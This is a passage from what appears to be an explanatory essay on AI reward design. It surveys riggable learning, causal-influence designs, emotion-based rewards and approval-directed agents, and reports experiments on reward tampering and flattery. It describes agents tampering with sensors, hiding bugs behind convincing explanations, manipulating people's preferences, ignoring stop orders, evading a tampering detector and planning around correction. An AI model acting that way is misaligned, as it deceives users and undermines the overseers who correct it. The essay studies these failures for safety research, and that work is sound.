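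Armstrong's example is an agent that thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and it predicts that if it asks which is right, the answer will be "cake". Asking would lead it to bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it remains evenly uncertain, and three deaths have an expected value of $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, so it avoids the question. Under his principle, the agent would have to adopt the answer as soon as it could predict it.

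The principle still lets the agent avoid asking in some cases. Suppose the agent can make three of whichever option turns out to be easy, cakes or deaths, but doesn't yet know which that will be. It expects to hear that the harder option is the right one. Hearing this would lower its expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it again avoids asking. The principle allows this because the statement favours neither cakes nor deaths on average. Armstrong's stronger version rules this out by requiring the equality to hold given any fact about the world. He did not know how to build an agent that satisfies it and suspected that it might be too strict to be useful.

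*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turned these ideas into two properties of a learning process. The process is *unriggable* if no policy changes the reward function the agent expects, on average, to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

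In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10 points, or a doctor, which is worth 1, and the parent's answer decides the career. The researchers trained agents on a small grid where each step subtracts 0.1 points, and scored them by the career the mother would name.

| What the agent knows | What it learned to do | Score by its own estimate | Score by the mother's answer | Best achievable |
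|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not on which career (uninfluenceable) | Ask the nearer parent | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career (unriggable) | Ask the nearer parent, the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" (riggable) | Go to the mother, then take the banker's money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" (riggable) | Ask nobody and take the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

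In the third row, the agent wastes four steps on a question whose answer it already knows. In the last row, it avoids asking because it can count the money at half value as long as it remains uncertain. A riggable learner may even accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother lost the child an extra point under both careers, the child would still ask her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

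An unriggable process can still lead an agent to behave very badly. For example, a coin toss might decide which colour an agent will play in a chess game and also set its reward function to favour that colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse which colour the reward favours. The two reward functions remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The consistency condition has a similar weakness, since a sensor that swaps two equally likely rewards satisfies it. An agent that takes only one action gains nothing from the swap, but the chess game suggests how it could gain once later moves depend on the reward function.

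Armstrong and colleagues point out that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. To keep the AI from influencing the process at all, designers would therefore have to settle in advance what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This would remove much of the benefit of human feedback, which is valuable because people can correct mistakes that the designers didn't foresee.

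### Designs that cut the causal path

Causal influence diagrams make it easier to see where an agent's incentives come from. They draw a decision problem as a network, with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it maximises and circles for everything else. An arrow from one item to another means that the first can affect the second. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to what it maximises. Even when such a chain exists, the agent may not have that incentive.

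In ordinary training from feedback, one such chain runs from the agent's action to the user's feedback, the reward function, and finally the reward. Everitt and colleagues examine designs that break this chain. In *direct learning*, which includes assistance games, the reward depends on what the user wants, and feedback is only evidence of what that is. Feedback then affects the reward only through the agent's later choices, so the agent has no use for feedback that misleads it.

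In the *counterfactual* design, the agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to an instruction in an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour can write the instruction itself. If it must instead maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched it on, writing its own instruction achieves nothing. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the harmless policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have told it to collect diamonds, so it collects them.

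Neither design stops an agent from tampering with the inputs to a correct reward function. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. A standard agent fills its view with fakes and walks to the goal area.

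A *belief-based* design, as Hibbard proposed, calculates reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. Because the agent can later clear the fakes from its view, it has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what it will see. A reward function based on these beliefs can therefore reward only real diamonds. A *history-based* design instead uses the full record of the agent's actions and observations. It can give reward only if the agent stepped up, stepped right and stopped, which is the best route to the diamond.

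| Design | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | The designer has a correct model of how feedback reflects what the user wants | The agent never observes those wants, so it cannot check the model against them |
| Counterfactual | The agent can predict what feedback the harmless policy would have produced | The agent may ignore corrections that only its actual behaviour prompted |
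| Belief-based | The reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs, and observations sometimes show real progress | An update to the agent's predictive model can change how it encodes beliefs, so the reward function misreads them |
| History-based | Some fixed sequence of choices reliably does the task | The designer may have to specify the solution, and could then program it directly |

The designs for feedback also assume that the feedback or reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if, for example, other people can inspect the agent's reward function, because the agent could then change the function to gain their cooperation. The counterfactual design has the drawback that the agent may ignore corrections. If a coding assistant deletes some files and the user tells it to stop, it may disregard the order, because under the harmless policy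 no files would have gone missing and the user would have had no complaint.

As a fallback, Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns by one of these methods but plans as if its learning process will never change. The agent then has no reason to resist when the user replaces that process, so the user can switch to a fixed reward function if the learning goes wrong.

*MONA* (2025) applied the same graphical test to a training method that judges each action by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner may have an incentive to control all later states and rewards. An agent trained with this method has no incentive to control any of them, but it can still have an incentive to influence the approval it receives for its current action.

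### Persuading a real person

These guarantees are harder to apply when the agent influences a person instead of a sensor. For the assistant that hides a bug behind a convincing explanation, the earlier figures can be read as chances of approval. Users approve the hidden bug 90% of the time, but the chance that they truly value it is 30% under $C$, so the consistency condition blocks it. The condition also blocks the honest fix, because users approve it 70% of the time and the chance that they truly value it is 80% under $C$. The theorem assumes that people report their true utility exactly whenever the sensor works, and with real users there may be no action that passes the condition.

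Loosening the test would allow the fix, but only if $C$ is accurate. If the designers estimate $C$ from past ratings, and convincing explanations inflated some of those ratings, $C$ may also predict 90% approval for the hidden bug, and the condition then allows the deception. To handle persuasion, designers need some ratings they know it didn't affect, just as the toy model needed states with a working sensor.

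An agent can get the answers it wants without touching a sensor. Armstrong lists subtler methods, such as choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired, using leading questions and exploiting ambiguous words. A direct learner with a correct model of people has no reason to do this, because it would expect tired or misled people to give less informative answers. If its model is wrong, it still isn't trying to bias the answers, but it may treat biased answers as accurate.

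The incentive to gather information can also lead an agent to steer people. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that act to put a person in situations where the person's behaviour reveals more about their goal. This may be harmless when someone is building furniture with a robot, but the causal designs set no limit on how intrusive the steering can be.

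Persuasion that changes what the person wants is a deeper problem. Everitt and colleagues consider a single, fixed task, so their diagram for direct learning has no arrow from the agent's actions to the user's wants. A diagram for a real person would need that arrow. It would create a path from the agent's action, through the person's wants, to the reward, so the agent may gain by changing those wants. Accurate knowledge of the person makes this easier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours learning individual preferences, warns that systems that do so could gradually shift those preferences towards the systems' own ends.

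Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also try to cut this chain in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the world *delicate* if designers can't easily say what they want for it and deliberate interference can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example. Their agent scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under a default action. A news recommender would then get no higher score for making a reader's politics more predictable.

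The recommender could still change the reader's politics as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also assume that the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that influence without intent is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically amid many influences, but they cannot prove that a system is stable. Beyond a single step, designers also have to rely on a causal model, because experiments cannot measure the effects that this objective requires.

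*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) offers a more practical version. It estimates the preferences a user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, and penalises the real recommender for moving the user away from those preferences. The random recommender serves as the harmless policy, and someone has to decide that its influence is acceptable.

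*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an AI should aim at when it can change a person's preferences. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first push loses the AI 100 points because Bob doesn't want it, but each later push gains 100 because by then he does. An AI that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment will convert him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps. Bob's preferences at each moment are a fidelity target, and the AI in this model knows them perfectly, yet it still gains by changing them.

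Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences can lock people into views they would otherwise have outgrown. It can also lead the AI to change their preferences, even though it seems to remove the incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues place the current-reward design of Everitt and colleagues in this group. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, so the AI encourages him to become one. Life as a poet makes him dislike it, but the AI keeps him at it, even though he loses 10 points per step by his new preferences. The objective of Farquhar and colleagues also fails here, because without the AI Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet.

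Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious. The strictest lets the AI act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, under every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. The guarantee from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues for assistance games has a related limit. It covers preferences that change from round to round, but only if the changes don't depend on what happens in the game. They also prove that when the changes do depend on the game, an assistant cannot always learn to help optimally.

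A ban on all influence would also rule out tutors and therapists, whose job is partly to change people. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a student who dislikes a subject until a tutor draws them into it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in this version, although the mathematics is the same. Designers therefore need grounds outside the causal diagram for judging which changes are legitimate.

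## The view that AI should be rewarded for how a person actually feels

The AI that keeps Derek writing poetry serves a wish he no longer has. If his new life makes him miserable, an AI rewarded for his mood would have a reason to let him stop. Rewarding AI for how people feel is attractive partly because it doesn't require them to predict or remember well what is good for them. In the cold-water experiment, an AI that minimised discomfort from moment to moment would have spared the students the longer trial.

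A training algorithm can receive only a report, a sensor reading or another model's estimate of how a person feels. Each of these is a feedback signal that an AI could learn to raise without improving how the person feels.

### Rewards that arrive after the event

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, propose that AI agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. Fortune (2026) reported that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found the start-up Ineffable Intelligence, and that he was known as one of the most dogmatic proponents of reinforcement learning.

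Silver and Sutton object that ordinary human feedback comes too early. An expert who rates a cake recipe without tasting the cake is guessing, and an agent trained on such guesses can't discover recipes that experts underrate. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted. People can supply such rewards by reporting whether the cake was tasty, how tired they are after exercise or how much their head hurts.

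Having the user wait to see the outcome before rating would help with the coding assistant. Suppose the user gives a rating of 0.9 if a bug is still hidden and 0.1 if it has resurfaced. If the bug resurfaces before the rating with probability $p$, hiding it has an expected rating of $0.9 - 0.8p$. Fixing it gets 0.7, which is higher when $p$ exceeds 25%. Delaying the rating doesn't help if the bug stays hidden for longer than the user is willing to wait.

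The user also helps to choose what counts as reward. In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs the reward as a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, that number might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's reported satisfaction is used to adjust the network, which can change the signals it combines. The agent learns mostly from the measured signals, and a small amount of human feedback is supposed to correct any misalignment.

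Silver went further in a podcast interview and described a system whose overall goal is to support human wellbeing. He suggested that if such a system began to cover the world in paperclips, people's distress would lead it to change course. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

### What an agent could do to a fitness tracker

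The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this plan fails. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he describes a way to game each of the proposed signals. An agent could raise a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. It could lengthen sleep with drugs. If exam results measure progress in Spanish, it could bribe the examiner. It could also game the signals closest to feeling, by coercing people into giving good feedback or altering them so that they show more signs of happiness.

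Byrnes thinks letting satisfaction reports adjust the reward doesn't solve this. He imagines the adjustment as a choice of weights on a hundred measurements, such as body mass index or company profits. If every possible set of weights rewards some dangerous behaviour, choosing the weights cleverly won't make the AI safe.

Byrnes supports that premise with examples but doesn't prove it. A weak agent might find a mixture of signals harder to game than any one of them, because it would have to fake several at once. But heart rate, sleep and steps may all come from the same watch, so tampering with the watch could fake all three. The agent can also influence the satisfaction report, which is meant to catch the fraud.

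The disagreement is largely about what happens when an agent needs correcting. Byrnes accepts that developers can usually catch an agent gaming its reward, change the reward and retrain the agent. He expects this to keep working for some time, but it stops working when an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. Silver's wellbeing system depends on signs of a person's distress reaching the agent and changing its behaviour. An agent that can foresee this could suppress those signs instead. Byrnes considers rewarding only short-term results, which would weaken the motive for such plans but also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

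### Training on a simulated user's emotions

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, built a reward from an estimate of how a conversation makes someone feel. The someone is a character played by a language model. Training works as follows:

1. The researchers give the simulator, DeepSeek-V3, a personality, a troubling event to talk about and a hidden wish, such as to hear sincere praise for something the character did.
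2. The model in training replies to the character's message.
3. The simulator works out what the reply was trying to convey, whether it served the hidden wish and how the character would feel about it. It moves an emotion score between 0 and 100 by up to ten points in either direction, then writes the character's next message.
4. The conversation continues until the character is satisfied, the score drops to zero or the turns run out.

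The reward for the whole conversation is the final score $e_T$ divided by its maximum:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

A conversation that leaves the character at 80 therefore gets a reward of 0.8. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 500 such scenarios and tested it on 100 others. Their best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply.

| Test | Before training | After training |
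|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, average final score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Emotional support, conversations ending below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Everyday chat, average final score | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 70.4 | 68.6 |

On emotional support, this small model came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model of the time, which scored 82.4. It was still well behind on everyday chat, where Gemini scored 83.3.

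Wang, Ma and colleagues call the emotion score "verifiable" and say it resists reward hacking. Each change in the score comes with written reasons, unlike an ordinary reward model's output, which is only a number. The variety of characters should also stop the model from settling on one style that pleases everybody. They also checked whether the model had simply learned to write more, and found that its replies grew longer only after its scores had risen.

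The length check rules out one trick, but flattery can be short. During training the model used more praise and more deep empathy, while advice stayed rare. The researchers read this as a move from shallow solutions to real empathy, but one would expect the same change from a model that had learned what the simulated characters like to hear. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character believes they did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree, so an honest reply might lower the score. Other characters wanted criticism or help in examining their own behaviour, so the reward didn't favour agreement in every scenario.

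DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, which makes it hard to separate empathy from skill at pleasing DeepSeek-V3. The researchers note that their standard simulator might respond well to general encouragement even when a reply missed the character's goal. They built a stricter one that reveals less and requires replies to address its goal. The best model scored 79.2 on the standard simulator and 59.6 on the stricter one. Any model would probably score lower on a stricter simulator, so the drop is weak evidence of gaming. Training with the stricter simulator gave worse results on both tests (66.4 and 44.7), perhaps because the model received too little reward to learn from.

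"Verifiable" here means that a reader can follow how the simulator arrived at its number. Training involved no person whose feelings could confirm that number. Wang, Ma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. That is a good reason to think the score measured something real before anyone optimised it, but extremal Goodhart failures also begin with a measure that does so.

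The simulator's instructions define the score as how much the character enjoys and engages with the conversation. A frank warning about a bad marriage or a drinking problem could score poorly and still spare someone years of misery. So even an accurate score would capture only a small part of how a person's life feels.

### Comparing several replies to the same user

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, used emotion to train a system that finds information and makes bookings. Their system, LUSTER, generates several replies at the same point in a conversation. A simulated user reacts to each, and its reaction counts as +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The reward for reply $i$, which they call the emotion advantage, is

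$$\tilde r_i = \frac{m_i - \bar m}{\sigma}$$

where $m_i$ is the reaction to that reply, $\bar m$ the average reaction and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If four replies get reactions of +1, 0, 0 and −1, their rewards are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Because the comparison starts from the same moment, the system earns nothing for meeting a user who was already cheerful. RLVER's reward uses the final score itself, so a pleasant character can raise it.

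However, the comparison doesn't distinguish good reasons for a positive reaction from bad ones. Feng and colleagues separated the effects by training versions of LUSTER on different rewards. All four versions below had first learned from examples labelled with emotions.

| Further training | Task success | Simulated sentiment (−1 to 1) | Missing or invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
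| Sentiment reward only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task-success reward only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Rewarding sentiment alone produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that the system could please the simulated users with incomplete or made-up replies. Someone who is falsely told that their hotel is booked feels fine until they arrive, but a reward based on their next reaction doesn't count how they feel later.

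The result didn't hold for every model. With Phi-3.5-mini in place of Llama-3.2-3B, the sentiment reward raised task success from 47.5% to 49.8%. Positive sentiment can accompany task success but doesn't guarantee it.

Feng and colleagues also asked paid participants to use the system and say how they felt afterwards. LUSTER averaged 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for a version without emotion modelling or reinforcement learning. Participants judged that LUSTER had completed the task in 90.9% of cases, compared with 87.8% for the other version. These differences are small, each system received about a hundred ratings, and the researchers report statistical significance only against an older system. LUSTER also asked for clarification more often (in 72.7% of conversations, compared with 53.1%), which may explain part of the improvement. Participants rated LUSTER after it had been trained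 on both rewards, so the results don't show how real people would have rated the version trained on sentiment alone.

### When people report their own feelings

Replacing the simulator with a real person's report would remove one layer of guesswork, but psychiatrists know the limits of self-reports well. Tahseen, in *When AI Colludes* (2026), points out that a patient facing detention may play down psychotic symptoms to stay free, while one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate distress. Someone who has spent years in institutions may describe their needs in terms they learned there. Clinicians compare such accounts with their own observations, with what relatives say and with how the illness usually develops.

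Tahseen uses the clinical term "collusion" for accepting an unreliable account without checking it. An AI system can do something similar if its training rewards agreeing with what people say without checking whether they are right. She argues for involving clinicians in designing training data but leaves open how much they would improve the data.

People may have a motive to exaggerate how they feel, so a sensor could help check their reports. But the same reading can go with different feelings. A fast pulse may come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs. An AI rewarded for slowing a person's pulse could earn the reward by giving them a sedative. Combining the pulse with a self-report would expose some of these cases, as long as the AI could not influence both.

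### Rewarding what the agent believes

A different approach ties the reward to the agent's belief about someone's feelings. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes a hypothetical mechanism in the human brain that he calls Sympathy Reward. A person would get a positive reward when they believe that someone they care about feels good, and a negative reward when they believe that person feels bad. He hopes to give future AI systems something similar.

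This works even when the friend is far away. Byrnes gives the example of a large spider. People find the thought that it is still in the room unpleasant, not just the sight of it, so they deal with the spider instead of learning to shut their eyes. For the same reason, an agent with Sympathy Reward wouldn't be satisfied by a smiling photograph of a friend it believed to be in pain. The idea resembles the belief-based design for the diamond gridworld, with another person's feelings in place of the diamonds. Developers would have to identify the AI's thoughts about those feelings to reward it for them.

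A belief can be easier to change than the thing it is about. Byrnes lists several ways people stop feeling sympathy without relieving anyone's suffering. They look away, see the sufferer as an enemy or as less than a person, decide the person doesn't matter much, or persuade themselves the person is fine.

Sympathy Reward depends on having the other person in mind, which gives an agent a reason to forget someone who may be suffering. Suppose the agent thinks a friend is equally likely to feel fine, worth 0, or to be in pain, worth −10. If it thinks about the friend, its expected reward is −5 before it does anything to help. If it turns its attention elsewhere, its reward is 0. An agent that scored the state of the world by its best estimate would count −5 in both cases, since ignoring the friend doesn't make them feel better. Byrnes suggests that people often help anyway partly because they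 like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

The mechanism can also let people game the agent, because someone who acts sad convincingly can get help they don't need. And it may cause the agent to treat the wrong things as having feelings. An AI that gave weight to the welfare of teddy bears could spend resources on them that people needed.

### If the measurement were perfect

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that the result could be terrible even if an AI knew exactly how everyone felt. He describes an AI with a strong Sympathy Reward and nothing to balance it. It might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or replace humanity with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The AI wouldn't be misreading anyone's feelings in either case, so measuring them more accurately would only help it produce these outcomes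 more efficiently.

Most people want more than to feel good. Some want to go on living normal lives, and others want adventure or a difficult project that often makes them unhappy. Byrnes notes that sympathy already tempts people to override such wishes, for example by slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Other, stronger motives usually stop them.

His proposed counterweight copies those motives. Approval Reward, which people get from believing that others think well of them, can grow into pride in being honest and in respecting what others want. An AI with both drives would care how people feel and would also be ashamed to drug them. Byrnes has three doubts about this:

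- People may behave well partly because someone might catch them. A very powerful AI would have little to fear. He concludes that some motives of this kind could survive such an imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up in the right way.
- The pull towards pleasure might win slowly. An AI that respects social norms could shift the norms, a little at a time, until people accepted the drip. An AI with foresight might notice what it was doing and object, but he doesn't regard this as certain.
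- Nobody knows how strong each drive should be. If sympathy is strong enough, it crushes everything else, and if it is weak enough, it does nothing. Byrnes thinks there should be a useful range in between, though he concedes that the argument isn't airtight.

A small made-up example shows how the useful range could disappear. Suppose an AI scores each option as $w \times \text{feeling} + \text{respect}$, where $w$ is the strength of sympathy.

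| Option | Feeling | Respect for people's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 2 | 10 |
| Help them, with some intrusion | 5 | 9 |
| Put everyone on a drip | 20 | 0 |

Helping scores highest when $w$ is between about 0.33 and 0.6. Now suppose the AI discovers a better drug, and the drip gives a feeling of 100. Helping is then never the best option, whatever the value of $w$. The AI leaves people alone when $w$ is below about 0.10 and uses the drip when $w$ is above that. With these numbers, helping can't score highest once the drip is worth more than 32. A balance that works for one AI could therefore fail for a more inventive one. An absolute refusal to drug people against their will would avoid the problem, because no amount of pleasure could outweigh it. Byrnes hopes that pride in one's own conduct can work somewhat like this, but his second doubt is whether it would last.

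Someone who believes that only pleasure matters could accept the drip, and Byrnes grants that it isn't the worst possible future. For everyone else, the objection decisively rules out making pleasant feeling a powerful AI's only goal, however the AI learns what people feel.

This objection has less force against giving feelings a smaller role. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the user picks the goal, so relief from a headache earns reward because the user asked for it. The drip would violate that request if the reward follows what the user meant. Distress can also be a useful warning that an AI is confidently pursuing the wrong thing, as it would be for Derek. Byrnes wants an AI to have some sympathy despite the risk, because he thinks sympathy is a large part of why people care about preventing suffering at all.

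## The view that AI should seek a person's present approval of each action

An AI that aims to satisfy a person's preferences or give them pleasant feelings can achieve that outcome by changing the person. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that pursues no such outcome. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. *Abstract approval-direction* defines this rating, $V(a)$, as the extent to which the overseer would, on reflection, consider action $a$ good.

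The agent uses the overseer's judgement as it stands now and doesn't plan to win approval later. Suppose an assistant could brainwash its user. Asked today, the user would rate this action 0, but a brainwashed user would rate it 1. The two kinds of agent differ in whose rating they use:

$$\text{rating-seeking: } \max_a \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{after } a}(a)] \qquad\qquad \text{approval-directed: } \max_a V_{\text{now}}(a)$$

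The first agent brainwashes the user, and the second has no reason to.

Seeking present approval also helps with the two people in Carroll and colleagues' examples. Bob doesn't want the first push towards conspiracy theories, so the AI never gives it, even if he would enjoy later ones once converted. Once Derek dislikes being a poet, the AI stops keeping him in that role, because it goes by what he thinks now. The AI could still change a person gradually if they approved of each small step when it came.

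Christiano also expects the design to tolerate mistakes. *Act based agents* points out that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. An agent with a somewhat wrong model of its user would still "ask the user what to do" and not manipulate them, and the user could then correct the rest. This is plausible if the errors leave the model vague, but less convincing if the model has learned a precise, wrong rule. For example, a model that has learned that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity could predict that they would approve of something terrible.

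### The same solution at a higher level

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* compares this design with the observation-utility agent. That agent solves the easy problem of wireheading, and approval direction is meant to solve the hard one. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, sets the two side by side:

| What the agent maximises | How it cheats | What to judge plans with instead |
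|---|---|---|
| The output of a utility function | It edits the function | The current, unedited function |
| A human's evaluation | It deceives or manipulates the human | The current, unmanipulated human |

An AI can run a utility function on any plan because the function is software, but the current human has limited time to evaluate plans. Byrnes notes that even one human on an ordinary day considers several plans per second, or millions per year. Useful AI labour might need billions or trillions of evaluations, of plans written in terms that no human can read. The AI therefore needs a learned model of the overseer, and it follows that model even where the model differs from the real person. An agent that searches hard for the highest-rated action may well find actions on which the two differ.

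The other difficulty is that the overseer may not understand the plan. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and must decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". An accurate imitation of the overseer can't judge this idea, because the overseer doesn't know what the words mean. An ordinary goal-directed agent could try it and let the overseer judge the result. Demski describes the same problem in terms of competition, since agents that plan ahead have an obvious advantage.

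Christiano accepts that these agents have only as much foresight as their users. *Act based agents* argues that the user need only come close to the AI's ability, perhaps taking days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds. Users could also get help from other people and AI systems. To help overseers keep up, Christiano proposes iterated distillation and amplification (the "IDA" of Byrnes's title), in which people use the current AI to help them oversee a slightly stronger one, then repeat the process. Byrnes doubts that these algorithms would work very well and wants to keep the idea of approval direction without them.

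### Pride as an approval-directed motive

Byrnes finds a working example in human psychology. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and would love to have his approval. Alex could win it later by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But as Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of the plan itself, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. The plan immediately feels bad to Alex, which gives him a reason to drop it even if he is sure it would work.

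Byrnes traces this feeling to Approval Reward, his proposed counterweight to Sympathy Reward, which he believes is innate. Approval Reward makes the thought of an admired person's disapproval unpleasant in itself, so people can act from pride even when nobody is watching. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes adds that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, even though they can't be planning to brainwash it into liking them, because it doesn't exist.

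But the same reward also makes people want status, which is a desire for future approval. A superintelligent AI with this desire might brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so they could adore it more. A designer would need to copy the pride without most of the status-seeking, and nobody yet knows how.

One reader of Byrnes's essay asked what would correct the imagined overseer if its approval drifted away from what is actually good. The same reader thought that people who work on philosophy or long-term strategy mostly want the approval of real colleagues. Another suggested that an AI might come to want the approval of other AIs, whose values could then drift together. Byrnes replied to the point about colleagues that it doesn't matter what usually motivates people. He argued that if a few people sometimes act from pride, even when they expect those they care about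 to despise them for it, then a brain can work this way, and engineers might learn from how it does so.

That is a fair reply for someone studying motivation, and Byrnes says he has no plan for building such an AI. But the reply leaves open the question about drift, which is again the problem of the learned stand-in. Alex behaves honestly only because the Hugh he imagines values honesty, whatever the real Hugh is like.

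### Rating one action while taking another

Two lines of experiment have tested simpler versions of the idea, using a rating for each action instead of an imagined overseer. The older one deals with an agent that can tamper with the rating as it arrives. If the agent waited for a rating before taking each action, no action could corrupt its own rating, but this would be very slow. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, found a faster way to get a similar effect. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Training uses that rating only to adjust how likely the agent is to choose the rated action.

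Suppose an agent can gather apples, which the overseer rates 1, or push over the device that displays the rating. The overseer rates pushing 0, but pushing adds 5 to the displayed rating. The agent currently pushes half the time.

| Action | Average rating when the agent asks about the action it takes | Average rating when it asks about a separate action |
|---|---|---|
| Gather apples | 1 | 3.5 |
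| Push the device | 5 | 2.5 |

In the last column, both actions gain 2.5 on average from tampering, so gathering keeps its lead of 1. The general proof works in the same way. Let $\delta(k)$ be the overseer's true rating of the action $k$ that the agent asks about, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The average training update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

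The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to one. The average update is therefore the same as if nobody had tampered.

The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues describe in *REALab* (2020). The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and then opens a door to reach a large one worth 10. A neural network trained on the true rewards acted as the overseer, and it was not designed to penalise tampering.

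| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, with no blocks in between | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from rating actions one at a time. The agent that sought approval for the action it took didn't seek out the blocks, but it threw them when it happened to pass them. Asking about a separate action reduced tampering to 6%, the same rate as the agent that received its true reward directly. That agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so the remaining tampering was probably accidental. In a second pair of agents, which used a different learning algorithm, the method reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

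The tampering detector was less reliable once an agent trained against it. It caught an ordinary agent in 98% of episodes, but an agent that trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

The proof assumes that tampering changes every action's rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may specifically raise their own ratings, such as a campaign to convince users that campaigning is good. The proof also assumes that the overseer judges accurately, although judging an action is harder without seeing it carried out. Neither assumption suits the coding assistant, because a user has to read a convincing explanation to rate it.

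### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Google DeepMind's *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies similar reasoning to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come later, so it can teach an agent to spend early steps preparing to cheat. MONA credits an action only with

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

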